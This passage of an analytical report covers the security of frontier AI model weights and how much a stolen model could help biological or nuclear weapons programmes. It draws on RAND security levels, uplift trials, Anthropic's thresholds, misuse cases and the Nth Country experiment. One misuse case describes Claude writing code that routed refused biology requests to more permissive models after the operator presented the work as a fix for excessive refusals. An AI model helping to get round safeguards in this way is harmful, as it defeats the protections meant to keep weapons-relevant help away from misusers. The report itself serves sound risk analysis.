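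Supplier risk is probably the hardest problem for a company to fix by itself. At SL5, hardware and software should come only from the developer or an extremely reliable source, but a large data centre contains equipment from many manufacturers. *America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, warned that leading American data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and cheap sabotage, partly because they depend on components made in China.

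At SL5, the developer would keep the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. This is a large exception for a business that sells access over the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It said SL5 was not yet possible and recommended developing specialised hardware to protect the copies in commercial use. Until that hardware exists, full isolation is more practical for unreleased models, which may be the developer's most capable.

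### The cost in speed

The main drawback of SL4 and SL5 is slower research. AI researchers make progress by running many experiments on a model and sharing the results, and these levels restrict who can access the model, on which machines and through which software. At SL5, an engineer could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault, even if the fault was disrupting the company's service. Some of the measures require new buildings or changes to data centres and could take years. RAND also expects SL5 to require help from the national security community.

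A developer that is the only one to accept these delays will fall behind its competitors. It would also suffer only part of the harm from a theft, since the victims of a weapon would mostly be other people. Even a company that took the danger seriously would therefore have a commercial reason to stop at SL3. This is the best argument for a shared requirement, which would slow all the competitors at once, at least within one country.

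### Protecting the methods as well

Securing weights helps less if a rival can steal the methods and train an equivalent model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore defined five parallel levels for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They held a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025 and identified 44 ways to steal these insights. Six are specific to this kind of secret, including surveillance of workplaces, looking over someone's shoulder, and drawing information out of employees in conversation. The experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, because they rely on the company's mistakes, such as an exposed password or a badly configured system.

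A developer can keep weights on servers and off laptops, but it can't confine what its employees know in the same way. Its main defence is to let each person learn only what their work requires. At the second level this is an informal habit. By the fourth, encryption separates the areas of work so that a planted employee could reach only one of them. The company also restricts foreign travel and reviews what staff publish. The fifth level adds living quarters on site. Dividing knowledge would be especially awkward for AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas, and the experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the disruption.

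A state with enough chips and engineers could use stolen methods to train its own model without safeguards. A terrorist group could not, but it could use stolen techniques for improving a finished model, since these are often cheap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such techniques could let small teams or even individuals amplify the abilities of publicly available models. A group that learned one and downloaded an open-weight model would not need to steal weights.

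### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, who worked for the White House National Security Council and has studied the two companies' security. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a state like China. She said better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling supply chains and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, said the companies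 could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because RAND itself advises companies to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive, so an outsider may miss some of the best defences. An outsider may also miss weaknesses, so the true level of security could be higher or lower than reported.

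Anthropic's Risk Report, published in August 2026, makes the same point about states. Faisal writes that it described the company's security as inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which dates from 2025. It listed sophisticated insiders, and states that string together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the current safeguards. This means that Anthropic does not claim its safeguards would stop these attackers, though the attackers would not be certain to succeed. Anthropic added that no frontier developer had reached the necessary standard.

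*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, also puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. So the conclusion that the leading companies can't reliably keep out a capable state does not depend on the two unnamed sources. It is still disputed whether these companies fully meet SL3, which matters because that level should stop terrorist groups, crime syndicates and insiders. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders may be enough to explain a rating slightly below SL3.

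According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment. It also said that protecting the most powerful models was a matter of national security and that companies and government had to cooperate on it. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Experts who spoke to the *Financial Times* also wanted closer cooperation between companies and government, because the US government has classified intelligence about what foreign attackers can do.

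OpenAI tightened its security in 2024 and 2025. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* describes fingerprint checks at its offices and stronger physical security at its data centres. OpenAI also introduced "information tenting", which limits who can learn about a project. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of the same newspaper report, says staff developing the o1 model had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. To protect its weights, OpenAI blocked all internet connections that it had not specifically approved. It sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

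Some of these precautions resemble ones that RAND recommends only at the higher levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for instance, list biometric access control at the fourth level of their scale for protecting methods. But a company does not reach SL4 by adopting a few SL4 measures, because an attacker can use any route that is still open.

The *Financial Times* story appeared two days after the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though not an immediate or widespread one. Discoveries like these give foreign intelligence services another reason to break into the companies' systems. A copy of the unpublished research could be enough for them, even without the weights.

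### How much protection a dangerous model needs

Companies have not agreed on how securely to guard a model that could help with biological or nuclear weapons. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended protection roughly equivalent to SL2 for a model that could substantially help people with limited resources cause mass casualties with such weapons. It reserved SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

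The recommendation of SL2 looks low, given that RAND's table classes a well-resourced terrorist group as an SL3 attacker. It can be defended on the grounds that the people who would gain most from such a model are amateurs or small groups, who could not carry out an SL3 operation, but this defence holds only if nobody passes the model on. A crime syndicate could steal it to sell or publish, and amateurs could then get it without breaking into anything. DeepMind's ranking makes more sense if the main fear is that a rival state will steal a model to speed up its own AI research. For the spread of weapons information, SL3 seems a more sensible minimum.

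### Leaks, thefts and attempts

The best-known leaks of weights happened after the developer had given copies to outsiders, not through a break-in at a closed company, so the developer's own security was not the only thing protecting the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND cites both leaks and counts them as one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

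Theft of other secrets from technology companies has a longer history. RAND's examples include Operation Aurora, which compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies, and a Motorola software engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while he secretly worked with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case shows how much an employee with ordinary access can take, although the files were not model weights.

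Intruders have also got into leading AI companies' systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported 2023 intrusion in which a hacker compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The group got in on the day of the limited release, using access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

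Tom's Guide's *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model* cites a Bloomberg report on the incident, but "lost control" is an exaggeration. The reports describe people using the model without authorisation, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could end their access. The incident is still a bad sign for premise 1. Anthropic regarded the model as unusually dangerous and had kept the list of users short, yet outsiders were using it on the first day, and they needed far less than a state's resources.

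Bengio and colleagues found in December 2025 that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed, and none of these cases changes that. Coverage of the *Financial Times* story a year later describes companies that are vulnerable to theft but does not name any stolen model.

### How much the lack of known thefts proves

This is more reassuring about criminals than about intelligence services. A criminal who stole a model would probably demand a ransom, offer it for sale or publish it, and the public would probably hear about it. The LLaMA leak became known because somebody posted the file. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might never notice the theft or might prefer not to announce it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND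 also says that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance that a criminal group has stolen a frontier model at 30%, and thinks there is an 80% chance the public would know by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the 30% to about 8%. If the suspected thief is a state, and the chance of the public knowing is only 20%, hearing nothing should lower the 30% only to about 26%. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals and terrorists do not have a stolen frontier model, but very weak evidence that states do not.

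The distillation campaigns provide some indirect evidence that the Chinese companies Anthropic accused did not have Claude's weights. Alibaba, for example, would have had little reason to query Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts if it already had them. But a Chinese intelligence service might have stolen a model and not told the companies, since sharing it would increase the risk of exposure.

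The lack of known thefts up to 2025 is also weak evidence of how hard states will try from now on, partly because it covers years when models were less worth stealing. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights hardly mattered, and states may have agreed. A model that can find new attacks on encryption is a far more valuable target.

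## What a stolen model could add to biological weapons knowledge

Someone who stole a frontier model would still be a long way from having a biological weapon. Making one requires information, practical skill, materials and an intent to cause mass harm, and a model helps much more with information than with the rest. How much it helps also depends on who is using it. Developers' security is more likely to stop amateurs than intelligence services, so the first holder of a stolen model would probably be a state or a well-organised criminal group. States already employ trained biologists, whereas most of the public debate has been about beginners.

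### Information, skill, materials and intent

Information is what a model supplies most readily. It can summarise research papers, explain a method and suggest why an experiment failed.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions do not fully convey. In biology it includes keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A model can describe these skills and comment on a photograph, but the user still has to practise. Tacit and written knowledge are not fully separate, because an experienced scientist can describe much of what they know about failed experiments, and a model may have learned from those descriptions.

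A model can give advice about materials but can't supply them. Controls on materials therefore work equally well whether the buyer's advice came from a stolen model or a textbook. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS*.

Intent has to come from the user, though a model might affect it. When RAND (2026) published a strategy for preventing AI-assisted biological attacks in August, its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI was lowering "technical, operational and motivational barriers". Guerra may have included motivation because people who would once have dismissed a project as hopeless might attempt it if it looks achievable.

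The effect of a model's help with one step of a weapons project is hard to guess, because the chances of success at each step multiply. Modest help with every step can matter more than a lot of help with one. To use invented numbers, if a project has five steps and a team has a 50% chance of getting through each, it would finish about 3% of the time. A model that raised one step to 90% would lift this only to about 6%, while a model that raised every step to 70% would lift it to about 17%.

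### The trial with 153 novices

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other resources they already have. The largest public test of uplift in a biology laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. By then, frontier models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helped people do laboratory work.

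The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and divided them at random into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube. One group, of 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them to use the equipment or told them which supplies to choose, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

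The main measure was whether people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The model users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all participants. The closest to significance was growing cells, where 68.8% of the model users succeeded against 55.3% of the others. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The model users also mastered it about six days sooner.

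The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but few people succeeded in either group. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The trial does make it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists in a summer.

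The model also seemed to help a little with nearly every step, which can add up over a long project. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of model users than non-users completed every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

The reasons for the poor results matter for judging later models, because a better model can stop giving wrong advice but can't do much to improve a beginner's hand skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn hand skills best by watching. But the models also made mistakes that beginners could not spot, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences and supplies. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, working with RAND. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they found that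 the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

Specialists had regarded growing cells as a skill that passes from mentor to student, yet more than half of the participants who had the internet but no AI learned it in eight weeks. Tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier on this task than experts had expected.

The trial left out much of what a weapons project would involve. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and supplies, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants worked only four hours a day and could not study at home, and the newest models they used for most of the trial are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

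### OpenAI's test of a model it was about to give away

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model, partly by training it further on biology. A thief could alter a stolen model in the same way.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reports that the larger version of gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang interprets OpenAI as concluding that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI itself made a milder claim, that the release might add marginally to what open-weight models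 could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier.

On these figures, stealing OpenAI's closed model in mid-2025 would have given somebody almost nothing more in this area than downloading a free one. That is good evidence for the sceptics about that summer, but a written test can measure only the part of tacit knowledge that people can write down. The test also may not distinguish a useful assistant from a much better one once every good model scores close to the experts.

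### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic rates its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

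CB-2 is the more relevant threshold when a state steals a model, because a state has laboratories and ordinary scientists but may lack a few specialists. CB-1 matters more if the model later reaches people with little training.

The higher threshold has changed several times. In March 2025 it covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to the history in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026). By February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the threat as moderately resourced groups, including expert-backed teams, using novel weapons to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic revised the threshold again on 26 May to "better track the threat model of concern", and the August edition of the *Risk Report* covers the change.

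In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic's new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. A model could also help by making existing experts much faster without replacing them. This omission may matter less in practice. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, describes Anthropic's assessment as covering whether models can meaningfully accelerate expert researchers as well as substitute for them. But a narrow definition still gives the company more room to decide that a fast and useful model does not meet it.

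Over 2026, Anthropic has become less confident that its models cannot help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons. In February it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do so. It still placed Mythos 5, released in June, below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A state that stole the weights would be a well-resourced actor with a model without safeguards, so this is probably the most direct statement any developer has made about the danger of such a theft.

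Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in its September system card for Opus 5.5, it treated that model as having reached CB-1 too. Treating a model as having crossed a threshold is partly a precaution and does not require proof that the model can do what the threshold describes. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, its most capable released model, was still below CB-2.

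### Experts working with Mythos 5.2

Part of the evidence for the November decision came from teams of experts who used Mythos 5.2 on demanding research problems. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

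If 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 made this kind of work seven or eight times faster. That is a large uplift for people who were already experts, and the novice trial gave no reason to expect it. But the figures are based on graders' estimates and participants' opinions, and no comparison group tried the task unaided. Feasibility matters most for a weapon, and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for it. Anthropic found that the model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was or citing research that was only superficially relevant.

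A trained scientist might spot many of those failures, which a novice could not, and so keep the time saved. This suggests that current models may help experts more than beginners, at least with planning. The main published evidence on novices may therefore understate what a state would gain from stealing a model.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold but complained that nobody had said what result would have put it over. He doubted that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, similarly told Canada's House of Commons in February that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

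Outsiders have seen only some of the evidence. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report, in what another edition of Homeland Security Newswire's *OUR PICKS* describes as the first external review of its kind. MCNAIR worked from public material and noted that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on tests that need many human participants. These tests are slow and expensive to repeat, and new models are now released every few months.

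### Five cases of possible misuse

Tests of a model's abilities don't show whether anyone is trying to use it for a weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It said that, as far as it knew, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

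| Subject of the research | Who was using Claude | What the safeguards did | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread better and evade immunity | Virologists on a reseller's platform; the work was planned for a military institute | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher, apparently at a credible institution | Confined the work to two weak models | Mostly clerical, including data analysis and study planning |
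| How orthopoxviruses evade the immune system | A customer of a reseller | Did not block the work | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, with software to optimise them | A state-supported researcher | Allowed most of the work | Development of the catalogue and software |
| Computer redesign of toxins | A researcher on a national programme | Allowed most of the work | Research support and progress reports |

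The case of the mosquito-borne virus shows how hard people will work to use a closed model. The reseller's platform served dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, and hid their locations. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform so that more permissive models received the biology requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

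In the bird flu case, the classifiers worked as Anthropic intended. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but could discuss the work only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which cannot do expert-level biology. Anthropic estimated that the help was limited, and much less than a stronger model would have given. It also thought the research group probably had physical samples of the virus. Better advice might have made a real difference to a group that already had skill, a plan and probably the materials.

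The toxin research went ahead because Anthropic had designed its classifier mainly to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The researchers were trained scientists studying new compounds, some of which could become painkillers. A classifier strict enough to stop them would also stop much medical research.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. The figure counts research projects at selected institutions, and Anthropic did not present it as a count of weapons programmes. It shows that scientists working for such states want access to American models and will break the rules to get it. Anthropic took its findings as evidence of this, and "not of the imminence of biological threats".

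### Why intent was hard to judge

The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Knowing how an orthopoxvirus evades immunity is as useful for preserving or strengthening that ability as it is for weakening the virus. The original application for the mosquito-borne virus concerned making it more harmful, but the later documents emphasised functions the altered virus had lost. Both an honest scientist and one who had learned what the classifiers block might write that way.

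Anthropic points out that openly stated malice usually indicates an unsophisticated user. A capable weapons programme would give researchers respectable tasks, and they might not know what the work was for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If one of these scientists had used Claude, they would have had no bad intent, so even a perfect reading of the conversations might not have revealed any.

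The five cases were suspicious mostly because of information about the users: hidden locations, invented identities, military institutions and, in the last case, instructions to keep descriptions vague. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to people whose identity and institution it had checked.

### The same model without classifiers or monitoring

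Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which is restricted, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They differ in their safeguards. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks and pass the request to the older Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations that want to use Mythos for biology have to apply. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would have the restricted model without applying, and could then start removing its trained refusals.

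For this reason, tests and records of misuse on safeguarded models tend to understate what a thief would gain. With a stolen model, the bird flu researcher would not have been confined to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. People who fear detection disguise what they are doing, and a model gives less useful advice when the description is vague. Someone with a private copy could instead explain the real aim, supply the actual results, ask again each time an experiment failed, and train the model on their own unpublished data.

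This criticism does not apply to all the evidence. Hong and colleagues had the classifiers switched off, so classifiers do not explain why the novices did so badly. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 was explicitly about the model without safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers are not always running even on the developer's own systems.

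A stolen copy could also be worse than the original in some ways. The weights do not include the search tools and other software that a developer builds around its model, and even Anthropic's expert teams reported significant problems with the products and tools they used. A state could probably build adequate replacements. One of the Chinese defence researchers Anthropic banned in 2026, for work on electronic warfare, was already running another model on an internal network and had connected it to their own software. A small group would find it harder to build replacements.

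### What sceptics reply

Sceptics often argue that a lack of laboratory skill, not a lack of information, stops people from making biological weapons. The novice trial gives them some support, because about 95% of the participants who used frontier models failed to complete the central tasks, even with a laboratory and supplies. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also found that many hurdles remained, though Homeland Security Newswire quotes an expert from the same article who expected the situation to become much riskier within a year unless somebody intervened.

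The argument from skill is much weaker when the thief is a state, since a state can train or recruit specialists. But for the same reason, a state may not need the model. The Soviet Union built an enormous biological weapons programme before modern AI existed.

A stolen model might let a state develop biological weapons with fewer people. The size of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, was a weakness because every scientist who understood its purpose could reveal it. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and later described how the programme worked. If a model could replace rare experts, fewer people would need to know the secret. No current model can do this if Anthropic's judgement on the CB-2 threshold is right, but the possibility is a reason to take that threshold seriously even for countries with plenty of biologists.

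Sceptics also point out that models learn mostly from published literature, which a trained team could read for itself. This is a good argument against a stolen model containing a hidden recipe. Anthropic's own tests found that Mythos 5.2 was strongest at reviewing literature and analysing data and weak at judging which ideas were new or important. It mainly helps experts work faster. Saving 13 working days once would hardly matter to a programme lasting years, but saving a similar amount on every question could shorten the programme considerably if reading and planning are the main source of delay. If most of the time goes on growing, testing and waiting, the gain would be small.

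For a state, the decision to build a weapon may matter more than the knowledge a stolen model could add. RAND's strategy distinguishes lone individuals from well-funded groups and state programmes. Governments may be able to stop a lone individual by cutting off information and materials, while a well-funded group or state programme is more likely to be deterred by the consequences of an attack or the chance of being caught. A stolen model would not change how a government views the risk of retaliation, though it might make a secret programme seem easier to hide.

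The danger from people with less training depends on whether the first thief keeps the model private. If the model spread further, it would reach the people described in Anthropic's lower threshold, which several current models have met. The only large laboratory trial of such people in this report used models from mid-2025, so its mildly reassuring result is weak evidence of what they could do with a copy of Mythos 5.2.

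## What a stolen model could add to nuclear weapons knowledge

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which comes from large industrial plants and, unlike a virus, cannot be grown from a small sample. A stolen model could not supply this material, even if it answered every physics question correctly. It may also have less secret information to offer than it would in biology. Researchers publish most of what they know about pathogens, but the United States has kept the details of nuclear weapon design secret since the 1940s, so a company that trains a model on public text should not have had access to them.

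A stolen model would probably add less to a nuclear weapons project than to a biological one. But making fissile material takes knowledge as well as factories, and a capable model might work out some secrets from what governments and scientists have published.

### Restricted Data

US federal regulations (eCFR) define Restricted Data, a legal category of secret information, as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified or moved to another category.

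Read literally, this would cover much ordinary reactor engineering. In practice, Department of Energy officials presume that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs, even for retired weapons, and the critical steps in making the material are classified.

Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. But the Department of Energy presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is secret until its classification office has reviewed it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a legal analysis from Princeton University, that the doctrine applies no matter who produces the information, even an undergraduate. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton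 student who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976 and whose work the government then classified.

The "born secret" doctrine applies less automatically to private work than its name suggests. Only the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary can classify information that a private party produced independently, and the department must then publish a notice, though it need not give details. This happened to SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium. The Federation of American Scientists first reported that as the only case, but corrected itself after the department's classification director recalled at least one other, which also involved lasers.

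### When a model infers a secret

A model might produce Restricted Data even if its training data contained none. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, unclassified facts can become a classified statement when someone combines them in a particular way. A large collection of unclassified material can also become classified if it is complete or well chosen enough. Language models are good at finding and combining scattered facts. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, made a similar point about a surveillance court's opinion, noting that a foreign government might use a language model to infer what the blacked-out passages contain.

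An inference can be wrong, though, and a model may offer several plausible answers to the same question. Someone outside a weapons programme has no easy way to tell which is right. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or comment on it, even when it has appeared in the open literature. A thief could therefore end up with a design containing errors they can't easily find. The developer likewise cannot tell whether its model has revealed a secret or made one up.

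Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance of legal liability if a model puts nuclear secrets together from public sources. Perhaps only a closed model's answers would count as secret, since filters can stop a secret from reaching the user, but an open-weight model's weights might themselves count as secret. By that reasoning, a stolen model's weights might too, because the thief can run it without the filters. The threat of prosecution may make developers more careful beforehand, but it would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Zhang and Henderson also wonder whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

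It is also not quite certain that commercial models have never been trained on secrets. Leaked information stays classified, so public websites may contain Restricted Data, and developers have no list of secrets to check their training data against. Governments may also start deliberately training models on secrets. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a repost of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train versions of commercial models inside secure data centres. Those versions would not necessarily include nuclear secrets, but a stolen copy could contain information that no public model contains. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that work between AI companies and the national laboratories moves sensitive data across more organisations, some with weaker security than others.

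### The Nth Country Experiment

The best historical evidence on how far secrecy protects weapon design comes from an American experiment. In the early 1960s, officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get nuclear weapons. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory tested from May 1964 to April 1967 whether a few capable physicists could design a bomb without secret information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

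The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how the laboratory kept the experiment fair. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began the work, and Robert Selden joined them in 1965. They could use the open literature and unclassified computer support. They and their oversight committee communicated only in writing, so that no expert could give away an answer with a facial expression. The three physicists had security clearances because anything they designed would be secret as soon as they wrote it down.

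In the 1960s, three people designed a nuclear bomb using a library and a computer, in about three person-years of work. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at their laboratory, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A model that helped somebody produce a basic design today would therefore be helping with a problem that people have already solved without one, which weakens the case for fearing a stolen model as a source of design secrets.

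Frank said the three physicists were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that just any three would have succeeded. A model might therefore help a group more if it cannot recruit physicists that good. How much more is unknown, because nobody has published a version of the experiment with weaker physicists and a frontier model.

The experiment also stopped at the design. The participants assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and a supply of plutonium. An appendix to their report estimated that a typical plant for making the plutonium would cost $60 million (very roughly ten times that in today's money), employ several hundred people and cost about $10 million a year to run. With 300 employees, such a plant would use three person-years of labour, the amount spent on the design, in less than four days. The designers had rarer skills, but they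 could have worked while others built the plant, so a model that produced the whole design in an afternoon would hardly have brought the weapon closer.

Frank argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to transfer, so he rejected the popular idea that an atomic secret could pass from one country to another on a few pieces of paper. The National Security Archive connects his argument with tacit knowledge, which in weapons work includes engineering skills and the judgement of experienced colleagues. A model has an advantage over blueprints because its user can ask why something is the way it is. But it could not watch the user's technicians at work as an experienced colleague could, and its explanations would come from the public literature.

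### The hydrogen bomb article

The Nth Country physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland tried to explain how such bombs work in an article for the American magazine *The Progressive*, using public material and interviews with scientists and government employees. The government sued to block publication of the technical parts.

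In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the US government sought to stop a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Its lawyers argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before. The main worry about a model that infers secrets is that it could do the same. Judge Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and he granted a preliminary injunction. He also observed that Morland had needed expertise to recognise which information was relevant and to ask the right questions. A frontier model could now supply some of that expertise.

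Warren thought that even with the article, a country would still need a large and sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists to build the weapon, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But he worried that the article might let a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and get the weapon sooner. The most realistic view is probably that a stolen model might likewise help a project that was already possible avoid some mistakes.

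The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers published it, the government dropped its case, and the magazine printed the article that November. Higher courts never decided whether the government may suppress a synthesis of public facts, so the case is a weak guide to how judges would treat a model's answers. The value of the information is also unclear. Five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979, and only India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested one. Publication evidently did not lead many more countries to build the bomb, but outsiders cannot tell whether it saved India or North Korea any time.

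### Government tests and the nuclear classifier

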